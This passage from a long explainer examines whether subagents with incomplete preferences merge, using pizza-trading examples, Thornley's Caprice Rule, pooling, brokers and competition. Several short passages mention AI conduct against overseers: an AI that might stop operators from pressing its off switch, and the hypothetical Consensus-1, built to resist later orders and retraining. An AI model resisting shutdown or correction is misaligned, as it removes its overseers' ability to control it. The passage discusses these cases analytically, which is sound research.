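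Separate control can avoid this difficulty if each part has physical control of its own area. If the anchovy seller phones only David and the pepperoni seller phones only John, neither man can block the other's trades and neither has to promise anything. It is unclear how often subagents are this well separated. For example, the part of a person that wants to sleep can spoil the morning's writing even if a timetable reserves the morning for writing.

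### Looking ahead instead of signing a contract

The argument for merging in *Why Not Subagents?* assumes a committee that considers one trade at a time and refuses any that a member dislikes. Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences can instead compare whole sequences of trades. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, the agent rejects any sequence if another available one ends in something at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It picks arbitrarily among the rest.

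Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni. It won't keep mushroom, because pepperoni is better by both John's and David's standards, so it trades for anchovy. It may then trade for pepperoni or stop, since neither anchovy nor pepperoni beats the other by both standards. Either way, it has avoided the loss that was supposed to push it into completing its preferences.

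Wentworth objected that an agent usually doesn't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that it can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that after trading mushroom for anchovy, the agent has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni. If it plans to accept that offer, the trade has an expected value of 2 for John and 2.5 for David. Mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David, so the agent should still trade. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is only 40%, trading is worth 1.8 to John, which is less than mushroom, so the agent may trade or keep mushroom without making a mistake.

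The rule can even replace the contract in the two-trade deal, where each round brings only one offer. Before the round begins, accepting both kinds of offer is better by both men's standards than refusing both, so the agent won't plan to refuse both. It can stick to whatever plan it picks without accepting a trade it thinks is worse.

If the agent can't look ahead at all, it may miss pepperoni. Thornley argues that this puts no pressure on it to change because, like someone who didn't buy a winning lottery ticket, it never finds out what it missed. A designer who could foresee the offers might still want to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences, but that doesn't always help. Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to an offer of a better version of A, and the other half, choosing A leads to an offer of a better version of B. The agent misses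 the improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or picks at random. A fixed preference helps only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other.

The Caprice Rule is a good answer for a single agent whose preferences have gaps, but it helps much less if John and David are real parts that can each veto a trade. John would allow the trade for anchovy only if he trusted David to allow the next one, and David would rather stop at anchovy. The rule permits stopping there, which would leave John with 1 instead of the 2 he would have had by keeping mushroom. So a committee that adopted the rule would still have to settle where to stop and make sure David complied.

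### Whether the gaps close anyway

Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, resembles the Caprice Rule. The agent may pick any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless that plan was strictly worse at an earlier point than another plan that is acceptable now. An agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, however many choices it faces.

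The proofs cover agents that plan in different ways. For agents that make a new plan at every step, the result under uncertainty requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they intend to do after it. The result doesn't require this for agents that reason backwards from their later choices. Agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it are the easiest case.

But each choice the agent makes can limit its later ones. If it turns down pepperoni and keeps anchovy, it can't later swap the anchovy for mushroom, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni it refused. It then acts as though it preferred anchovy to mushroom, although it began with no preference between them. One of Thornley's readers concluded that the Caprice Rule merely completes the agent's preferences a little at a time. Thornley agreed that they could become complete once the agent had chosen from a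 wide enough range of options, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

Petersen distinguishes between what an agent picks and what it was willing to pick. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay, and an onlooker can then predict where it will end up. That doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, since it may go to the water if it faces the same choice again. Petersen argues that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead is in the mule's position. It settles arbitrarily on a plan and carries it out, though it would still have been willing to pick another.

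Unforeseen options can narrow the agent's choices, but only up to a point. Suppose its options fall into groups, and it can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. Petersen proves that, however many choices the agent faces, it can choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are groups. For example, someone who can rank ten coffees and ten teas but can't compare coffee with tea will never have to settle between the best coffee and the best tea.

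The proof doesn't apply to every set of preferences. Mushroom and pepperoni form one group and anchovy forms another, so with only those three toppings the agent can always choose freely between pepperoni and anchovy. If sausage is added, the toppings no longer divide into these groups, because the agent can compare sausage with all of them. Petersen also leaves out cases where chance events and unforeseen options occur together.

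Wentworth was not persuaded by the argument about foreseen choices. He thought that an agent that picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences has still completed them, just all at once. His example was an AI system meant to be neutral about whether someone presses its off switch. If it settled on a plan in which nobody presses the switch, it might then prevent its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to prevent this. Their discussion left open whether an agent that only acts as if its preferences were complete would behave differently from one whose preferences are complete.

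Whether an agent stays divided depends largely on how long its plans last. If it picks one plan for its whole life, it will act from then on much as if its subagents had merged. But if it keeps meeting options it hadn't considered, it will have to choose again, and may favour John's tastes one year and David's the next.

Thornley also concedes that an agent may have no reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers sausage to cheese would resist a change that made it choose cheese. But if it has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, it would have no such reason to resist a change that made it always choose anchovy, since it doesn't now think anchovy is worse. Looking ahead therefore removes one pressure to merge, but the agent would still be willing to go along with any other.

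### Combinations that every member prefers

Lee and colleagues model a subagent as a probability distribution that scores each outcome by the logarithm of its probability. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Pooling the subagents combines their probabilities into one distribution, which then governs what the whole agent does.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them together, after raising each to the power of its owner's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two members whose weights are β and 1 − β, the pooled probability of an outcome is

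P = P1^β × P2^(1−β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose John and David both strongly favour sausage and disagree about what comes next. The table gives them equal weights.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 for John |
| David alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.358 for David |
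| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 for each |

No linear pool can help one member without harming another, and this one harms both. The logarithmic pool benefits both men because it gives little probability to anything either strongly dislikes, which leaves more for the sausage they agree on.

With only two outcomes, there is no third option the members could agree on, and logarithmic pooling can't make them all better off because the pooled probability always lies between their own. Suppose John gives pepperoni 80% and anchovy 20%, and David gives them 60% and 40%. Their pool gives pepperoni 71%, which raises David's average score by about 0.04 and lowers John's by about 0.12. If they favour different toppings, both lose. With three or more outcomes, some, but not all, groups of any size can gain as John and David do in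 the table.

The test is strict because it compares being in a pool to ruling alone. Choosing the decider at random fails the test, but in the two-trade deal it left both men better off than their vetoes did.

The test is also lenient in one respect, because part of John's gain from the logarithmic pool comes from choosing his own favourite more reliably, which he could do without David. The model has him choose sausage only 90% of the time, but he could improve his score to −0.105 on his own by always choosing it.

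The theorems also concern who benefits from a pool, assuming that everyone reports honestly and stays in it. In the example, David could claim probabilities of 80% for sausage, 0.1% for pepperoni and 19.9% for anchovy. His score, measured by his true preferences, would improve from −0.318 to −0.266, while John's would fall to −0.352. John would still do slightly better than he would alone, so he might not leave even if he found out. But he could lie in the same way, and nothing in the model prevents this.

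Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent can gain from joining a pool while one of its own subagents loses. If David's taste for anchovy were one of several subagents within David, it might have good reason to block a pool that benefited David as a whole.

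## Forces that could merge the parts anyway

A subagent can block a merger only if the merger needs its consent. Someone who can rewrite the whole agent doesn't need John's or David's permission. Even if no one has that power, a broker might arrange a merger, or competition might wear down agents that stay divided. The parts might also become capable enough to enforce their own deals.

### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted designer

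The pizza committee is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs a contract. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent myopia and suggest that it makes sense if one party trades and another plans. For example, a far-sighted designer might have chosen a short-sighted agent's preferences beforehand. That designer could be evolution or stochastic gradient descent, which trains most neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to improve their scores.

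Such an optimiser does not need to leave every subagent better off. When seven rounds in ten begin with mushroom, lifting both vetoes means John loses 0.1 a round and David gains 1.1. John would never agree to that, but a designer who maximises the sum of the two men's gains would impose it.

Thornley accepted that a far-sighted optimiser could improve a short-sighted agent in this way and called it a cool result, but thought it didn't prove what people usually want such arguments to prove, which is that a capable agent would notice its own losses and start to act like a utility maximiser. A short-sighted agent doesn't notice its losses, so the argument can be used to predict what its optimiser would do, but not what the agent itself would choose.

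One reader answered that the argument may never have shown more than this. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade around the cycle repeatedly, but it might not mind, since each trade gives it something it prefers. On this view, the reason to expect advanced agents to avoid such trades is that some selection process has penalised their losses.

### When the optimiser has nothing to gain

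In Thornley's case of two equally common opportunities, even the optimiser would gain nothing by filling the gaps. In the pizza example, suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between mushroom and anchovy. In some rounds, choosing anchovy leads to an offer of pepperoni, and in the rest, choosing mushroom leads to an offer of anchovy with olives. If both kinds of round are equally common, an agent that chooses mushroom with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is one half for every value of *p*. At any other odds, the probability of missing an improvement depends on *p*.

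The table adds the two men's utilities, assuming that olives make anchovy worth 1 more to each of them and that the agent always accepts the second offer.

| How often anchovy leads to pepperoni | What the agent chooses | Chance of missing an improvement | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any fixed or random choice | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 60% | Always mushroom | 60% | 2 | 2.2 |
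| 60% | Either at random | 50% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 60% | Always anchovy | 40% | 2.2 | 2.4 |

At 60%, the designer can help both men by making the agent always choose anchovy. But this rules out olives, and Thornley points out that the policy with the fewest missed improvements isn't always the best. If anchovy with olives were worth 6 to David, he would average 2.7 when the agent chose at random and only 2.4 when it always chose anchovy.

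Exactly equal odds are unlikely in practice, so an optimiser will usually have something to gain. Wentworth made the related complaint that the agent in Thornley's examples is only indifferent to having its gaps filled and never prefers to keep them. He expected such ties to matter less in a larger world with many kinds of trade. The gain may still be small. At odds of 51 to 49, committing the agent lowers its chance of missing an improvement by one percentage point.

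No fixed choice gets the figure below 40% in the second case. To do better, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and it can then avoid the losses and keep its gaps by following the Caprice Rule. The reader who had defended selection found it odd to imagine an optimiser strong enough to remove these losses but too weak to remove the short-sightedness that causes them.

### What evolution and training can change

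The parts of a body survive and reproduce together or not at all, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them. One of Ngo's readers argued that this makes the individual a special scale. People in a community have partly separate fates, so evolution has favoured competition between them as well as cooperation. The reader thought current training methods probably favour the single AI model in a similar way, because developers usually train each model alone.

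This argument applies better to organs than to motives. The part of a person that wants to finish a thesis and the part that wants to sleep also share one fate, yet evolution has left both in place, perhaps because having both served people's ancestors well enough. An optimiser merges parts only as far as merging improves what it is optimising for.

An optimiser could also make the parts trustworthy without changing their goals. Ngo thinks groups often hold together because they have trained their members in what he calls procedural values, such as honesty. His example is the honesty box in a small town, where customers pay with nobody watching, although they and the seller care about different things. Dai thought ordinary self-interest could explain this, since someone might see a thief, and in a small town the damage to the thief's reputation would far outweigh the value of the goods. Ngo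 replied that the group instils the habit in people, rather than each person working this out and storing the answer.

If training made John and David honest in this sense, it would remove their commitment problem without merging them. They could sign the two-trade deal and keep to it without needing a shared utility function.

How quickly the parts merge depends on the optimiser. A designer who can edit an agent's decision rule could merge its parts in an afternoon, a training run might take weeks or months, and evolution needs many generations. A designer can also impose a merger without getting holdouts to agree. But the subagents then depend on the designer's goals instead of each other's promises, and the designer can change the weights later. Dai saw the same problem in company mergers, where the owners have to keep managers loyal.

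The designer's power might also deter outside agents from merging with this one, as with the corrigible AIs in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The designer could rewrite the weights that the two agents had agreed on.

### Paying a broker

A broker could arrange a merger for a share of the gain. *Why Not Subagents?* uses this idea to challenge economists who deny that a real market has a representative agent, which Wentworth and Lorell take to mean a single utility function that summarises the market's preferences. It asks why those economists, if they are right, haven't become rich by arranging such mergers. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and then selling them. One reader imagined an entrepreneur approaching opponents of local development who keep vetoing each other's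 plans. The entrepreneur would offer each of them a contract to give up some vetoes with a probability chosen so that everyone expects to gain.

The challenge is weaker because nobody seems to have shown that markets lack a utility function. A reader who had searched the economics literature with a colleague found a proof that a market's utility function can't take one restricted form, but no general result. The reader thought economists use "representative agent" to mean that a market behaves like a typical individual in it. Economists could then deny that a market has a representative agent and still accept that it has some utility function of its own. The challenge would also be weaker if competition had already produced most of the trades that would make markets behave roughly like one utility maximiser, a possibility Wentworth himself raised.

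The other is that profitable opportunities can last a long time. Wentworth gave the example of Renaissance, a trading firm full of physicists, mathematicians and programmers, which earns far more than its staff and capital could earn elsewhere. If such gains persist in financial markets, where many clever people are looking for them, contracts could stay missing too.

The evidence that brokers often fail is better outside markets. Couples can hire lawyers and counsellors, yet couples in most of the European countries surveyed fell short of full commitment. A broker can suggest terms that neither spouse thought of and carry messages between them, but each spouse has the same reasons to mislead the broker as to mislead the other. The broker's advice also doesn't stop either spouse from breaking an agreement.

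A broker who stays involved can also help with that. Li and Wong (2026), in *Managerial Coordination in Decentralized Markets*, model buyers who can contract directly with producers or use an intermediary that assigns and monitors the work. By combining the changing demands of many buyers, the intermediary can keep a producer in work for longer, which gives the producer more to lose by cheating. In return, producers accept lower but steadier pay. But the intermediary also needs a reason to do its job properly, so it has to earn a share too.

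The pizza deal illustrates both effects. Suppose John meets David only every third round, and δ is 0.8 per round. The discount factor from one meeting to the next is then about 0.51, below the two thirds they need, so the deal fails. If a broker instead finds each man a suitable partner in every round and drops anyone who cheats, the relevant discount factor is 0.8, and the deal can hold.

The broker can charge each man up to 0.25 a round before the deal stops being worth keeping. But a man who cheats gains 1 and would pay the broker almost that much to overlook it. If taking the bribe would lose the broker one pair's fees, it must charge each man at least 0.125 to stay honest. An honest broker therefore takes between a quarter and a half of what the deal is worth. If δ is below 0.75, no fee keeps both the men and the broker honest.

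Subagents in the same person have less use for such a service because they already meet every day, but they might still benefit from someone who can propose terms. A reader of Ngo's work on coalitions noticed that most good methods of self-therapy resemble cutting a cake and letting someone else choose. The part that runs the therapy can offer the other parts a change but can't force it on them, which matters because its own view of the problem is biased. A broker like this could work within weeks if the parts like its proposals. It can't do much with a part that expects to lose from the change, and the other parts still have to trust it.

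### Competition from agents that merge

Even if no subagent wants to merge, agents that stay divided may lose ground to unified ones. In Dai's argument about low-cost coordination, the ability to merge is an important part of what keeps an AI competitive. A safety method that prevented an AI from merging with others would therefore put its users at a disadvantage.

In a later exchange with Ngo, Dai concluded that if utility maximisers can merge easily, other kinds of agents, including humans, have a reason to turn themselves into utility maximisers, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They would probably do this before understanding what their utility functions should be. Dai also expected agents with simple values, such as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, to have an advantage, because simple values are easier to write down and combine.

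Suppose an agent with complicated goals controls five units of resources. A coalition offers it eight, but only if it adopts a simplified goal that captures half of what it cares about. Joining is worth 4 to the agent and staying out is worth 5, so it refuses. If the coalition grows until the agent could keep only three units alone, it will join, even though the 4 it gets is less than the 5 it had before the coalition existed.

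Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) similarly suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might change its own utility function to cooperate, bargain and make promises more effectively. The same change could help it threaten others or resist blackmail, so an agent that has altered its goals for strategic reasons isn't necessarily a safer partner.

Ngo at first doubted that this pressure would matter much. He expected agents with explicit utility functions to be uncompetitive, much as hand-written symbolic AI couldn't compete with deep learning. He took the worry more seriously after thinking about companies and royal marriages, where simple goals seem to make mergers easier. He imagined a small council that decides how the world develops advanced AI. A dictatorship could agree to join if its dictator got a seat. A democracy would find this harder, because its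 citizens might not want their current leader to have so much power. A divided agent may have the same difficulty when an outsider offers it a good deal.

Ngo gave Dai three reasons for optimism. The universe is very big, so there is a lot to gain from bargaining. Most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they have a strong incentive to agree not to compete by simplifying them. And if each generation of agents faces destructive conflict with simpler successors, all the generations could adopt what Ngo calls a generational contract, under which powerful agents keep using some of their resources to serve the values of weaker ancestors.

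Another participant in the discussion objected to the first reason, arguing that a big universe gives an agent no reason to share if it values twice as many resources exactly twice as much. The second reason assumes much of what is in doubt, because an agreement not to simplify is a contract among competitors, and those who break it first can merge with each other. The third depends on later agents keeping promises to predecessors who can't punish them.

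That participant had a simpler reason not to worry. An AI could aim to keep humans alive and hand resources back to them later. This goal is fairly simple, even if the humans then use the resources in complicated ways. If that works, agents could merge on simple terms without giving up their complicated values, provided the merged agent hands the resources back.

Adopting the same goals wouldn't end all distrust either. Dai thought agents with identical values would have no reason to lie to each other. Ngo answered that an agent may be unsure whether another shares its values, and would then rather hold the resources itself, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

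Competition can be slow to favor merged agents. Suppose they begin with 1% of all resources and grow by 6% a year, while divided agents grow by 5%. The merged agents would need about 485 years to reach half. At 10% growth they would need about 99 years, and they could get there much sooner by seizing the divided agents' resources. A critic of the merging argument expected AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, with pressure building up at a similar pace. Someone replied that a gradual process could still end with advanced AIs acting as a single agent.

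History suggests that competition can also stop well short of a full merger. In a discussion of European conquests, one reader remarked that the conquering powers had coordinated well enough to defeat less organised groups but couldn't make peace among themselves. Perhaps better-coordinated groups also face harder problems, because they deal with a bigger and more complicated world.

These are all contests between whole agents or groups, and winning them doesn't give John a reason to trust David. But an outside rival can sometimes help by making their fights more destructive. In the example of Powell's condition where party 1's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the deal failed because the shift in power was 3.36 and the surplus from not fighting was only 2. That assumed a fight would destroy 20% of the value. If a rival took advantage of the fight and raised the loss to 30%, the shift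 would be 2.94 and the surplus 3, so the deal could just hold. Party 2 would accept it because fighting had become a worse alternative, even though neither party had become more honest.

### Parts that build their own enforcement

Soares expects capable agents to overcome these obstacles themselves. As a test, he imagines that everyone in a market is as clever as he is and very keen to get richer, and asks whether they could find some way to do it. If they could, he wouldn't count on any argument that they will pass up the money.

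He also thought they could agree on how to share the gain. A natural compromise gives each agent a utility halfway between the best and worst deals they could get, whatever scale each uses to measure utility. In the pizza contract with a single offer, the acceptable chances of David lifting his veto ran from 1/8 to 1/2. At 5/16, both men are halfway, with John on 1.65 and David on 2.075. They don't have to haggle, but they do have to be honest. If David convinces John that pepperoni is worth only 1.4 to him, the halfway point falls to 7/32 and David's true utility rises to 2.11.

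The subagents would still need something to hold them to the compromise. AI 2027 describes a hypothetical scenario in which two very capable AI systems, one American and one Chinese, together design a third, Consensus-1. Its first priority is to enforce the treaty between them, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. The two systems no longer have to trust each other, but they have to get the design right, because neither can overrule Consensus-1 afterwards.

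They may also disagree about who should pay for an enforcer. At δ = 0.9, the two-trade deal is worth 5 to each man over its whole life. If an enforcer cost 4, either would gain by building it alone, but each would rather wait for the other to do it. If δ were 0.85, the deal would be worth only about 3.3 to each, so they would have to share the cost, which would require another agreement.

Wentworth's pancreas and thalamus are the obvious counterexample, because they make no such deals. Soares replied that artificial intelligence threatens human survival and pancreases don't, and that this difference is no coincidence. Wentworth thought that the limits of existing systems mattered more than Soares allowed. We can learn about how intelligent systems work from organs, bacteria and financial markets, and even the traders in the best markets might not adopt a better way of making decisions if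 they knew of one. Learning what humans value requires a theory of how humans actually work, and many humans may be closer to a market than to a single agent.

The two positions are compatible, because Soares describes what very capable parts would do, while Wentworth describes the parts that exist. The pancreas and the thalamus work together without contracts because evolution shaped them together. If they are wasting energy that a trade would save, the waste will continue until selection happens to produce a fix.

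A person's subagents probably lie somewhere between organs and traders, and researchers disagree about where. In shard theory, an account of how values form, human values are sets of simple habits of thought that particular situations trigger. Such a habit couldn't design an enforcer or even see why one would help. Ngo thinks many important subagents are far more sophisticated, so much so that fully describing one would require describing a whole human. Such subagents could plan ahead and make deals, as Soares expects, but they would also be better at hiding what they want and evading whatever they had built to restrain each other.

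AI agents can already bargain in words, but so far they don't reliably build the institutions they need. In simulated markets studied by Imas and Krishnan, welfare fell by 88% when everyone used an AI agent, because the agents crowded each other out. The agents didn't come up with prices to deal with this, and most of the gains came back only when the researchers introduced a price mechanism. More capable agents may do better, and could do so quickly once they can design and check each other's enforcement.
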